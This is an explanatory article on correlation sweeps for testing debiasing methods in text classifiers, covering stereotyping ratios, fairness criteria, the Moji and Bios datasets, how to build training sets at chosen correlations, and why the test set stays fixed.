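# Testing debiasing methods by varying the correlation between class labels and demographic groups in training data

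## What the experiment varies and where it came from

Text classifiers sort documents into classes, such as happy and sad tweets, or biographies of nurses and surgeons. When most of the training documents in one class come from one demographic group, a classifier can learn to treat group membership as evidence for the class, and it then makes more mistakes on people who do not fit the pattern. Debiasing methods aim to reduce those mistakes by changing the data, the training procedure or the finished model. To find out when a method works, researchers train models with it on several versions of a dataset that differ only in how strongly class correlates with group, and score every model on the same test set. This series of training runs is a correlation sweep.

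In a simple example, a training set contains 100 tweets. Half are happy and half are sad; half are in African-American English (AAE) and half are in Standard American English (SAE). Two training sets with these totals can pair sentiment with dialect quite differently.

| | AAE, ratio 0.5 | SAE, ratio 0.5 | AAE, ratio 0.8 | SAE, ratio 0.8 | Total at either ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 25 | 25 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
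| Sad | 25 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Each combination of sentiment and dialect is a cell. The stereotyping ratio, *p*, is the share of a class that belongs to the group associated with it. In this experiment, it is the share of happy tweets that are in AAE, which equals the share of sad tweets that are in SAE. A tweet's dialect carries no information about its sentiment when *p* is 0.5 but a good deal when *p* is 0.8, and this correlation comes entirely from how the experimenter chose the tweets.

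At a ratio of 0.8, a classifier that ignored sentiment and labelled every AAE tweet happy and every SAE tweet sad would get 80 of the 100 training tweets right. At 0.5 it would get 50. Training favours whatever lowers the average error, so at 0.8 it pushes the model to use dialect as well as the words that express sentiment. This mostly harms predictions for ambiguous tweets. For example, a tweet's wording might be twice as common among sad tweets as among happy ones, in either dialect. At 0.5 the best guess is sad for both dialects, at odds of two to one. At 0.8 the odds that an AAE tweet is happy are four to one before considering the wording and two to one after, so the classifier labels it happy. It labels an SAE tweet with the same wording sad, at odds of eight to one.

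A benchmark with one fixed ratio tests a debiasing method only at that ratio. For example, a method might always divide the odds on happy by four for an AAE tweet and multiply them by four for an SAE tweet. At 0.8 this cancels the skew exactly, so the method would get full marks on a benchmark built at that ratio. At 0.5 there is no skew to cancel, and the correction would tilt AAE tweets towards sad. At 0.9, where the odds are nine to one, it would leave odds of more than two to one. Comparing results across existing benchmarks does not isolate the effect of the ratio, because the benchmarks also differ in task, text and number of classes. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, tested eight debiasing methods under many training distributions and concluded that results on the standard datasets alone do not support general claims about which methods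 work.

### Terms and fairness criteria

The examples in the table below use one imaginary classifier and a test set with 25 tweets in each cell. The classifier predicts "happy" for 20 of the happy AAE tweets, 15 of the happy SAE tweets, 5 of the sad AAE tweets and 10 of the sad SAE tweets.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target label (*y*) | The class that a model learns to predict | Happy or sad |
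| Protected attribute (*z*) | The demographic group attached to an example | AAE or SAE, as a proxy for race |
| True positive rate (TPR) | The share of examples of a given true class that the model labels correctly, here within one group | For happy tweets, 20/25 = 0.8 in AAE and 15/25 = 0.6 in SAE |
| TPR gap | The difference between two groups in TPR for the same class | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Demographic parity | The model predicts the class equally often in both groups, whatever the true labels | Met: 25 of 50 tweets in each dialect come out as happy |
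| Equal opportunity | The TPR gap is zero | Not met; it would be if the model also caught 20 of the 25 happy SAE tweets |
| Equalized odds | Both the TPR and the false positive rate are the same in both groups | Not met even after that repair: 5 sad AAE tweets but 10 sad SAE tweets come out as happy |

In symbols, the TPR of group *z* on class *y* is P(ŷ = *y* | *z*, *y*), where ŷ is the model's prediction.

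The imaginary classifier satisfies demographic parity although it performs worse for SAE writers on both classes. Most of the work on correlation sweeps in text therefore uses equal opportunity, which takes the true label into account. Equal opportunity originally applied to one favourable outcome, such as an approved loan. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends it to tasks with many classes by treating each class in turn as the positive one. With two classes, this stricter version is equivalent to equalized odds, because every sad tweet wrongly labelled happy is also a miss for the sad class.

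### The two datasets

Moji is a set of English tweets, each labeled with one of two sentiments and one of two dialects. To create the sentiment labels, Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, listed positive and negative emoji, gave each tweet the sentiment of its emoji, discarded tweets that contained both kinds, and then deleted the emoji from the text. The version now in common use has 100,000 tweets for training, 8,000 for development and 8,000 for testing. Its training set has a stereotyping ratio of 0.8, with the same 40/10/10/40 pattern as the small example above, while its development and test sets have equal numbers of tweets for all four combinations of sentiment and dialect. Han and colleagues pass each tweet through DeepMoji, a network pretrained on 1.2 billion tweets, keep that network frozen, and train only a small classifier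 on its output.

Bios is a larger and less tidy dataset, introduced in *Bias in Bios* (2019). De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues searched the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. The classifier predicts the occupation from everything after that first sentence. They inferred gender from the pronouns in the text, reasoning that people usually write such biographies themselves or know the subject, and they note that the binary label leaves out people who fit neither category. Some biographies have since disappeared from the web, so later studies use slightly smaller splits of about 257,000, 40,000 and 99,000.

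Occupations in Bios differ in both size and gender balance. The training data of Han and colleagues contain 76,748 professors and 911 rappers, and women make up 93% of dietitians, 91% of nurses, 15% of surgeons and 10% of rappers. No single stereotyping ratio describes such a dataset, but the variation in gender balance across occupations provides a rough natural experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues computed the TPR gap between women and men for each occupation and found that it correlated with the share of women in that occupation, at 0.82 to 0.86 for three kinds of text representation. After they deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", the correlations were still 0.71 to 0.74.

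They also proved that such gaps compound an existing imbalance. If women are a minority in an occupation and have the lower TPR, they are an even smaller minority among the people the classifier correctly places in it. For example, if the classifier correctly identified 70% of male surgeons and 60% of female surgeons, women would fall from 14.8% of all surgeons to 13.0% of those correctly identified. A recruiter who searched by predicted occupation would see the 13.0% figure.

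But occupations differ in more than their share of women. Nurses and surgeons write about different things, at different lengths and in different numbers, and any of these differences could affect the gap. A correlation sweep keeps the task the same and varies only the correlation between class label and demographic group.

### What the dialect label measures

The protected attribute in Moji is meant to represent race, but it is inferred from users' locations and the words in their tweets. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, started with 59.2 million geotagged tweets sent by 2.8 million users in the United States in 2013. They looked up the census block group of each tweet, an area that typically holds 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial composition of those areas for each user. A statistical model then combined these averages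 with the words of each tweet. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood could therefore still count as SAE if its vocabulary was typical of SAE. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets with a resulting probability above 80%.

The objection is that the group label partly depends on the words that the classifier later reads. This makes the group unusually easy to recover from the text, and the confidence threshold makes it easier still by removing unclear cases. Elazar and Goldberg call the dataset an extreme case of this. When they trained a network directly to predict the protected attribute, it reached 83.9% accuracy for race. On a second set of tweets, where annotators had determined the authors' gender and age from profiles, accuracy was 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age.

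Blodgett and colleagues also warn that many African-Americans do not speak AAE and that some of its speakers are not African-American, so the stereotyping ratio for race is probably lower than the nominal ratio. If one label in ten were wrong about the author's race, with errors equally common in both directions and for both sentiments, a set built at 0.8 for dialect would have a ratio of 0.74 for race. Better labelling would not fully solve this problem. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) distinguishes between the race people identify with, the race others perceive them to be, and the race they believe others perceive them to be, and holds that there are no "ground truth" categories to recover.

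Results on Moji are therefore about AAE-like and SAE-like wording. They probably overstate how much a classifier trained without debiasing would exploit a group that leaves fainter traces in text. They may also overstate the performance of methods that need to predict the group before they can remove it. Comparisons between ratios within Moji are more reliable because the labelling procedure is the same at every ratio. Bios has a milder form of the problem. The pronouns that supply its gender label stay in the text unless someone removes them, but a pronoun is at least direct evidence of how the writer describes the person. The dialect model is still in use despite this. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) applies it to political texts and labels each with the most probable of four varieties of English.

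### The 2018 experiment

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether adversarial training, which trains a network to make a second network fail at predicting the group, removes demographic information. They first measured how much there was to remove. They trained a recurrent network to turn each tweet into a vector and predict sentiment from it, then froze the network and trained a separate classifier, the attacker, to predict race from the vectors alone. Leakage is the attacker's accuracy. When the two groups are equal in size, accuracy above 50% means that the vectors carry information about the group.

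In the first condition, the training data had equal numbers of all four combinations of race and sentiment, so race did not help predict sentiment. The network predicted sentiment with 67.4% accuracy, and the attacker predicted race with 64.5% accuracy, although the network had never received a race label.

Such balance is rare in practice. Elazar and Goldberg give the example of a collection of CVs with as many managers as non-managers but few women among the managers. To imitate this imbalance, they kept the classes equal in size and split the groups 80/20 within one class and 20/80 within the other. They did the same for gender and age, and for a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user.

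| Task and protected attribute | Task accuracy, balanced | Task accuracy, 80/20 | Leakage, balanced | Leakage, 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 79.5 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 | 86.0 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 | 76.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 | 77.5 | 59.4 | 59.7 |

The attacker was trained and tested on balanced data in both conditions. If the vectors contained only the correct sentiment, an attacker could still score 80% on 80/20 data by guessing the race that usually goes with each sentiment, but it would score only 50% on balanced data. A score of 73.5% on balanced data must therefore come from information about dialect that the network picked up while learning to predict sentiment.

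Leakage rose in all four rows. The largest increase was 9 points for sentiment and race, the pair that later research adopted, and the smallest was 0.3 for mention and age, which is too small to mean much. The 12-point rise in sentiment accuracy would be expected if the evaluation tweets had the same 80/20 skew as the training tweets, since dialect would then help predict sentiment in both, so it is not evidence that the model grasped sentiment better.

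Some of the leakage may be specific to the sample. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, found that the attacker for the mention task generalised poorly to new tweets. In the original paper's own check for sentiment and race, after adversarial training, the attacker scored 56.0% on the development tweets and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in that training.

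Leakage also differs from unequal treatment. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that, on balanced data, zero leakage guarantees demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The argument holds for demographic parity but fails for the other two, and the imaginary classifier described earlier is a counterexample. It labels 25 of 50 tweets happy in each dialect, so an attacker who saw only its output could do no better than chance, yet its TPR gap is 0.2. This is one reason later studies report the gap itself.

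Earlier work had already held the totals fixed and varied only how labels and groups were paired. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, predicted from tweets whether a user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the potential confound. They sampled users so that the shares of each city and each gender stayed constant while the association between the two changed, in both the training and test data. They tested whether accuracy held up when the association shifted, but did not compare error rates between women and men. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, combined the two lines of work by replacing the single 80/20 contrast with training sets at ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and measuring the TPR gap at each.

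## Building training sets with a chosen correlation

All the training sets in a correlation sweep come from one pool of examples, each labeled with a class and a demographic group. The experimenter first removes the test and development sets from the pool, because otherwise the same text could end up in both the training and the test data. The experimenter then counts the remaining examples in each cell (a combination of class and group), chooses the share of the training set that each cell should make up, fixes the total size, draws the required number at random from each cell, and checks the result.

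### Two classes and two groups

LabHC's version of Moji on Hugging Face includes every tweet whose predicted dialect passes an 80% certainty threshold. Its cells differ greatly in size.

| Cell | Tweets | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Happy SAE | 1,471,427 | 65.6% |
| Sad SAE | 652,913 | 29.1% |
| Happy AAE | 73,013 | 3.3% |
| Sad AAE | 44,023 | 2.0% |

About 62% of the AAE tweets and 69% of the SAE tweets in the pool are happy, so AAE is weakly associated with sadness there. The strong association between AAE and happiness in the standard training set comes entirely from sampling.

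When the happy and sad classes are the same size, the stereotyping ratio *p* determines the proportion of tweets in each cell. In a training set of *N* tweets, the happy AAE and sad SAE cells each contain *pN*/2 tweets, and the happy SAE and sad AAE cells each contain (1 − *p*)*N*/2. With 100,000 tweets and a ratio of 0.7, the first two cells each contain 35,000 tweets and the other two each contain 15,000.

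The scarcest cell, sad AAE tweets, limits *N*. Balanced test and development sets of 8,000 tweets each take 4,000 tweets from every cell, leaving 40,023 sad AAE tweets. At the lower end of a sweep from 0.2 to 0.8, sad AAE tweets make up 40% of the training set, so each training set can have at most about 100,000 tweets without repeats. A sweep from 0.5 to 0.8 needs at most 25% from that cell and could use 160,000. Cleaner dialect labels reduce the available data. At a certainty threshold of 90%, the pool has only 18,409 sad AAE tweets, and the limit for the wider sweep falls to about 36,000.

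The final check is to recount all four cells in the file that the training program will read and to search that file for texts that also occur in the test set.

### Many classes

Bios has 28 occupations and two genders, which makes 56 cells. Choosing each share by hand would give the experimenter 55 free numbers and no obvious order in which to plot the results. Han and colleagues reduce the choice to one number, α, by mixing the original distribution *P* with a balanced distribution *Q*:

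P′(y, z) = (1 − α) P(y, z) + α Q(y, z)

Setting α = 0 gives the original distribution, and α = 1 gives *Q*. Values between 1 and 2 go past balance and reverse the original imbalances. There are two versions of *Q*.

Conditional balance makes the groups equal within each class and leaves the size of each class alone. With *G* groups, the formula becomes

P′(y, z) = P(y) [(1 − α) P(z | y) + α/G]

Joint balance makes every cell the same size, so it evens out the classes as well. With *C* classes,

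P′(y, z) = (1 − α) P(y, z) + α/(CG)

Conditional balance and joint balance both began as debiasing methods. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, trace conditional balance to work on images that removed examples of the larger group in each class, and joint balance to work that reweighted tabular records. A sweep built this way therefore passes through α = 1, where the data already have the balance that such a method is meant to produce, leaving it little or nothing to correct. On Moji the two versions are the same because the classes are already equal in size, and α = 0, 1 and 2 correspond to stereotyping ratios of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

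They differ on Bios. In the original training data, 90.8% of nurses are women, and female nurses make up 4.35% of all biographies. The table shows the figures for nurses in both versions.

| α | Women among nurses, conditional balance | Women among nurses, joint balance | Nurses in the training set, joint balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 70.4% | 73.4% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 3.6% |
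| 2 | 9.2% | 0% | 2.4% |

Under conditional balance, nurses make up 4.8% of the training set at every α. With two groups, setting α = 2 swaps the shares of women and men in every occupation, so no cell can become negative. With *G* > 2 groups, a cell becomes negative at α = 2 if its group makes up more than 2/*G* of the class.

Joint balance produces negative shares on Bios. At α = 2, the share of female nurses is 2/56 − 0.0435, or about −0.008. Han and colleagues replace negative values with zero, then divide every cell by the new total so the shares sum to one. By their published counts, seven cells are empty at α = 2: female nurses, male attorneys, male photographers, and both the female and male cells for professors and physicians. The remaining cells shrink by a factor of 1.29.

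If the cell for female nurses is empty, a classifier trains only on male nurses and must extrapolate to biographies of female nurses. Downsampling cuts the larger cells to the size of the smallest, so Han and colleagues note that an empty cell would leave an empty training set. FairBatch, which adjusts how often training draws on each cell, stopped with an error, and they report no results for it at α = 1.75 and 2.

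The loss of a whole occupation is harder to notice because training still runs without an error. Male professors disappear from the training set at α = 1.12 and female professors at α = 1.15. Professors make up 30% of the biographies, and the test set keeps its original distribution, so beyond that point no method can score above about 70% accuracy. Once physicians are gone too, the ceiling is about 60%. Fairness scores also become misleading, because a model that never predicts "professor" has a true positive rate of zero for both women and men, and a gap of zero counts as perfect fairness for that class. It is therefore best to stop a joint-balance sweep on Bios near α = 1.1. Conditional balance is better for studying the reversed half of the range.

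The caption of the paper's Figure 6, which shows the sweep with conditional balance, mistakenly places balance at α = 0. Balance is at α = 1 under the formula and in the paper's example of nurses.

### Why the stereotyping ratio is not a correlation

The stereotyping ratio gives the make-up of each class. The correlation between class and group also depends on how large the classes and groups are. For two classes and two groups, the usual measure is the phi coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables:

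φ = [P(happy, AAE) P(sad, SAE) − P(happy, SAE) P(sad, AAE)] / √[P(happy) P(sad) P(AAE) P(SAE)]

The phi coefficient is 0 when class and group are unrelated and 1 or −1 when each determines the other. With equal classes, it reduces to 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the ratio. For a ratio of 0.8, the full formula gives (0.16 − 0.01)/0.25 = 0.60, which equals 2(0.8) − 1.

If 90% of the tweets are happy and the ratio is still 0.8 in both classes, the training set is 72% happy AAE, 18% happy SAE, 2% sad AAE and 8% sad SAE tweets. Phi is then (0.0576 − 0.0036)/√(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.74 × 0.26), or about 0.41. As a side effect, the share of AAE tweets also rises from 50% to 74%.

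The drop in phi reflects a real change in how much dialect helps the classifier predict the label. At a ratio of 0.8, dialect changes the odds that a tweet is happy by a factor of four, whatever the class sizes. With equal classes, this is enough to change the best guess. When 90% of tweets are happy, the odds start at nine to one, so an SAE tweet is still more than twice as likely to be happy as sad. With that class split, dialect alone would change the best guess only at a ratio above 0.9.

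Phi is an incomplete summary on its own. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* that phi is proportional to the difference in the share of positive labels between the two groups, provided that the overall class and group shares stay fixed. In the example, these shares do not stay fixed, and the difference between dialects in the share of happy tweets falls from 0.60 to 0.28, a steeper drop than the one in phi.

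An experimenter can avoid the ambiguity by fixing the class shares, the group shares and phi, then solving for the cells. The share of happy AAE tweets is P(happy)P(AAE) plus phi times the square root in the formula above, and the other three cells follow by subtraction. This keeps the totals constant, as Landeiro and Culotta did, but limits the range of phi. If 90% of tweets are happy and half are in AAE, phi cannot exceed 0.33, the value at which the sad AAE cell is empty. When the target is unattainable, Roh and colleagues let the class and group shares change by up to a set amount, 0.1 in their experiments, and search for the cell shares closest to the original ones that produce the required difference between groups. They developed this method to match training data to the conditions a model will meet in use, but the same calculation can produce the levels of a sweep.

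For more than two classes or groups, the counterpart of phi is Cramér's V. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024), in *Less can be more*, define it as

V = √[(χ²/n) / min(G − 1, C − 1)]

where *n* is the number of examples and χ² is the standard chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the cell counts lie from those expected if class and group were unrelated. In AffectNet, a collection of face images labelled by emotion, they found a V of 0.19: women make up 60% of the happy faces and 28% of the angry ones. The published counts for Bios give a V of about 0.35. Under conditional balance it falls to 0.17 at α = 0.5 and to zero at α = 1.

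V has no sign, however, and on Bios it is 0.35 again at α = 2, where nearly all nurses are men. It also doesn't measure how the association is spread over the classes. *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on facial expressions, found that stereotyping affected models more when it involved several emotions at once, and that existing dataset measures failed to capture this.

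A study should therefore publish the full table of cell counts for every training set, together with phi or V, so that readers can calculate any other measure. The table is small for two classes and two groups, and for Bios it can go in an appendix.

### What to vary

A sweep can change the association between class and group, the balance between the classes, or both. Han and colleagues ran four designs on Moji. The table lists the cells in the order happy AAE, happy SAE, sad AAE, sad SAE.

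| Fixed | Varied | Example of cell shares | Phi | AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% happy | Ratio from 0.2 to 0.8 | At 0.2: 10, 40, 40, 10% | −0.60 to 0.60 | 50% |
| Ratio of 0.5 | Happy tweets from 20% to 80% | At 20%: 10, 10, 40, 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% happy | Ratio from 0.1 to 0.9 | At 0.2: 18, 72, 8, 2% | −0.62 to 0.62 | 18% to 82% |
| Ratio of 0.9 | Happy tweets from 10% to 90% | At 20%: 18, 2, 8, 72% | 0.62 to 0.80 | 18% to 82% |

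The sweep with equal classes is the easiest to interpret because only the association changes. The sweep at a ratio of 0.5 is its control. If a method does badly there, class imbalance is the cause. The other two designs are included because real datasets usually have both unequal classes and an association, but they are harder to interpret. When 90% of tweets are happy, raising the ratio from 0.1 to 0.9 also turns AAE from a small minority into a large majority, so a change in fairness could come from either the association or AAE's share of the data. When the ratio stays at 0.9, phi still changes with the class balance, peaking at 0.80 when the classes are equal.

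Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning*, had already varied the two factors separately on the same tweets and then raised them together. In one joint setting, 90% of tweets are positive and the ratio is 0.9; in the next, the figures are 95% and 0.95. Phi rises only from 0.62 to 0.67, but the smallest cell shrinks from 1% of the data to 0.25%, or from 1,000 tweets to 250 in a set of 100,000. A method that fails at the more extreme setting may therefore be failing because it has too few examples, not because the correlation is stronger. Raising both factors together is a reasonable stress test as long as each is also varied alone.

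A group's overall share of the data should also be treated separately. In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues distinguish representational bias, where a group is rare in the whole dataset, from stereotypical bias, where its share differs between classes. They first drew a subset of AffectNet with equal numbers of women and men for each emotion, then introduced one kind of bias at a time. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) applies the same principle to tabular data and medical images. It removes members of the disadvantaged group at set levels and tests wrong labels separately.

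#### Reversing the association

Many sweeps run only from balance (0.5) up to a strong stereotype. Extending the sweep below 0.5, where AAE correlates with sad tweets, shows whether a method reduces the classifier's reliance on dialect or applies a fixed correction. A fixed correction would help at 0.8 but increase the error at 0.2.

Testing the reversed half also shows whether equal cells are the fairest training data. They may not be, because one group's wording can be harder to classify and the pretrained network can carry its own associations. Han and colleagues' untreated classifier, for example, was fairer at 0.4 than at 0.5. Reversal draws heavily on cells that are often small, which limits the size of the training set. On Moji, it cuts the largest possible training set by more than a third.

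#### The number and spacing of levels

Two levels are enough to show that the correlation matters, but at least four, including 0.5, are needed to tell a steady decline from a sudden one. Each equal step in the ratio adds more evidence from dialect than the step before, with odds of 1, 1.5, 2.3, 4 and 9 to one at ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The difficulty for a debiasing method therefore increases most near the top of the range, so an extra level at 0.85 or 0.95 is likely to be more informative than one at 0.55.

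Computing time limits how many correlation levels a study can test. Han and colleagues tried 60 settings when they tuned adversarial training. Repeating that search at seven levels would take 420 training runs for one method, even with only one random seed per setting.

### Drawing the examples

#### With or without replacement

Han and colleagues sample with replacement, so the same tweet can enter a training set several times. This lets them build a training set of any size with any distribution, as long as no required cell is empty. But a repeated tweet adds weight to its cell without adding new wording, and the number of repetitions changes as the correlation varies.

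The effect is large if the pool is the standard Moji training set, which has two cells of 40,000 tweets and two of 10,000. Drawing *k* times with replacement from a cell of *n* tweets yields about *n*(1 − e^(−*k*/*n*)) different tweets. A resampled set of 100,000 would contain about 63,000 different tweets at a ratio of 0.8, 56,000 at 0.5 and 37,000 at 0.2. Even at 0.8, where the cell sizes match the original, the resampled set would lose more than a third of the original tweets. If accuracy fell as the ratio approached 0.2, the loss of variety could be part of the cause.

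Sampling without replacement avoids this but produces smaller training sets. Han, Baldwin and Cohn use it for downsampling, cutting every cell to the size of the smallest. On Bios the smallest cell is the 88 female rappers, so a jointly balanced set would have 56 cells of 88 biographies each, or 4,928 out of more than 257,000. Sampling with replacement to build a jointly balanced set of 30,000, the size Han and colleagues chose for Bios, would use each female rapper's biography about six times.

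If the pool is large enough, as with the full collection of tweets, it is safer to sample without replacement, at a size that every correlation level can support. If some cells are too small for that, the study should report both the number of distinct texts in each cell and the number drawn.

#### Constant size or constant minority count

If the total size stays constant, the cells that go against the stereotype shrink as the correlation rises. In a set of 100,000 tweets, each of these cells holds 25,000 tweets at a ratio of 0.5, 10,000 at 0.8 and 5,000 at 0.9. Raising the ratio therefore makes dialect a better predictor of the label and also leaves the classifier fewer examples that contradict the stereotype.

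The alternative is to keep those cells at, say, 10,000 tweets and enlarge the other two. The total grows from 40,000 at a ratio of 0.5 to 100,000 at 0.8 and 200,000 at 0.9, so accuracy may improve just because there is more data. Constant size is the better default because it keeps accuracy comparable between levels and corresponds to a fixed budget for collecting data. One extra run can estimate the side effect. If a balanced set of 40,000 tweets gives nearly the same results as a balanced set of 100,000, then cells of 10,000 are large enough, and scarcity is unlikely to explain the results at 0.8.

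Small training sets need particular care when there are many classes. Under conditional balance, a Bios training set of 30,000 contains about 106 rappers, and only ten of them are women at α = 0. A method's results for female rappers at that level therefore depend heavily on which ten biographies were sampled.

#### Fresh samples for each seed

Neural networks start from random weights, so researchers train each one several times with different random seeds and report the average and spread. Han, Baldwin and Cohn use five runs. If all the runs share one training sample, the spread leaves out the variation that comes from drawing different samples, which can make a method look more stable than it is. On the standard Moji training set, Han and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.00 for iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly removes the directions in a representation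 that linearly predict the group. A different sample of tweets would almost certainly have changed its score.

Each seed should use a new random draw of the training data, and all methods should train on the same draw for a given seed so that none benefits from a luckier sample. It also helps to shuffle the texts in each label-group cell once per seed and, at every correlation level, take the number needed from the start of that shuffled list. Neighbouring levels then share most of their texts, so differences between their results depend less on chance.

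### Resampling, editing or generating data

Random sampling within cells keeps the texts in each cell representative of that cell, but it can change other properties of the dataset. For example, if AAE tweets in the pool are shorter than SAE tweets, a set in which AAE is correlated with happiness will also associate short tweets with happiness. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, object to resampling because it alters the correlations between the label and all the other features. They instead edit the group attribute in selected records until phi reaches the value they want, and leave the labels and other features unchanged.

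Relabelling examples works for a table in which gender is one of the model's input columns. It fails for tweets, where the model infers dialect from the wording, because relabelling an SAE tweet as AAE would change the experimenter's records but not the classifier's input. In text, the features that correlate with the group are also much of what the sweep is meant to study, since a classifier uses them to detect the group. However, a sweep on Moji measures the combined effect of dialect and whatever topics and habits go with it, and cannot isolate the effect of dialect itself.

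Generating the association gives the experimenter more control. In image experiments, researchers colour handwritten digits so that each colour goes with a particular digit at a chosen rate, without changing the digit's shape. With tabular data, they can generate records that are closer to real ones. In *A framework for benchmarking discrimination-aware models in machine learning*, Cardoso, Meira and colleagues (2019) fitted Bayesian networks, which represent a dataset as a chain of conditional probabilities, to three real datasets. They multiplied the disadvantaged group's probability of a favourable outcome by 1 − β, generated new training records from the altered network, and tested the resulting models on the original data. In their toy example, β = 0.5 lowers that probability from 20% to 10% and widens the gap between the groups from 17 to 27 percentage points. This method can produce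 any number of records for a rare combination of label and group, but the records contain only the relationships that the network captured, and lowering one group's success rate also lowers the overall rate. A higher β does not always produce a stronger effect. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the measured discrimination of an ordinary decision tree stayed between 0.120 and 0.124 from β = 0 to β = 1, because the trees were much the same at every level. Resampled tweets and biographies keep the full variety of real language, so they are the better basis for claims about text classifiers, while generated data are more useful for checking why a method fails.

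## Choosing the test set, and why it stays fixed

A classifier trained on tweets whose class labels correlate with demographic groups learns that correlation, which can raise or lower its accuracy depending on the tweets in the test set. The size of the effect follows from Bayes' rule.

### What the correlation does to the best possible classifier

Suppose that a classifier can read the dialect of every tweet and has learned the training distribution perfectly. For an AAE tweet with wording *x*, the log-odds that the tweet is happy are

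log [P(happy | x, AAE) / P(sad | x, AAE)] = log [P(x | happy, AAE) / P(x | sad, AAE)] + log [P(happy | AAE) / P(sad | AAE)]

A tweet's log-odds of being happy are the sum of a part from its wording and a part from its dialect. Random sampling within cells keeps the wording part the same at every ratio, because the happy AAE tweets in the training set are always typical happy AAE tweets. The dialect part changes with the ratio. When the two classes are equal in size, a ratio of *p* means that a share *p* of the AAE tweets are happy, so dialect adds log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the log-odds of an AAE tweet and subtracts the same amount from those of an SAE tweet. In natural logarithms, this amount is 0 at a ratio of 0.5, 0.41 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.7 and 1.39 at 0.8.

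To see what a shift of 1.39 does to the predictions, we can replace each tweet's wording with a single score. The scores are normally distributed with unit variance in both classes and both dialects, with a mean of 0.7 for happy tweets and −0.7 for sad tweets. Because the class means are 1.4 apart, the wording contributes 1.4 times the score to the log-odds. This example is illustrative and not fitted to data, but the distance of 1.4 gives a realistic accuracy of 0.76 at a ratio of 0.5.

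At 0.5 the best classifier labels a tweet happy if its score is above zero. At 0.8 the threshold is −0.99 for AAE tweets and 0.99 for SAE tweets. The classifier therefore correctly labels 95% of the happy AAE tweets and 39% of the happy SAE tweets, a TPR gap of 0.57 when calculated from the unrounded rates. For sad tweets the rates are reversed, with 95% for SAE and 39% for AAE.

| Ratio in training | TPR gap | Accuracy, test set with the same ratio | Accuracy, balanced test set |
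|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The two accuracies at 0.8 belong to the same classifier. Tweets from the cells where it is right 95% of the time make up 80% of a test set with the training skew, but only half of a balanced one.

The choice between these test sets can determine whether a debiasing method appears to help or hurt accuracy. A classifier that ignored dialect would keep its cut-off at zero and score 0.76 on either test set at every ratio. Compared with the untreated classifier at a ratio of 0.8, it would score eight points lower on the skewed test set and nine points higher on the balanced one.

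Real classifiers have to infer dialect from the wording, which weakens the effect. If the classifier in the illustration guessed dialect with 83.9% accuracy, as Elazar and Goldberg's network did, and its errors were unrelated to sentiment, the shift at a ratio of 0.8 would shrink from 1.39 to 0.86. The TPR gap would then be 0.25, and accuracy on a balanced test set would be 0.72.

### The untreated classifier in three studies

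Three studies trained a small classifier on DeepMoji's output at ratios from 0.5 to 0.8, with equal numbers of happy and sad tweets. Ravfogel and colleagues ran this experiment first. Subramanian and colleagues repeated it, as did Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, which introduces a faster way to remove group information from representations. The table shows their results for the classifier without debiasing.

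| Study | Measure | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | F-score | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Shao and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | TPR gap | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | TPR gap | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
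| Shao and colleagues | TPR gap | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

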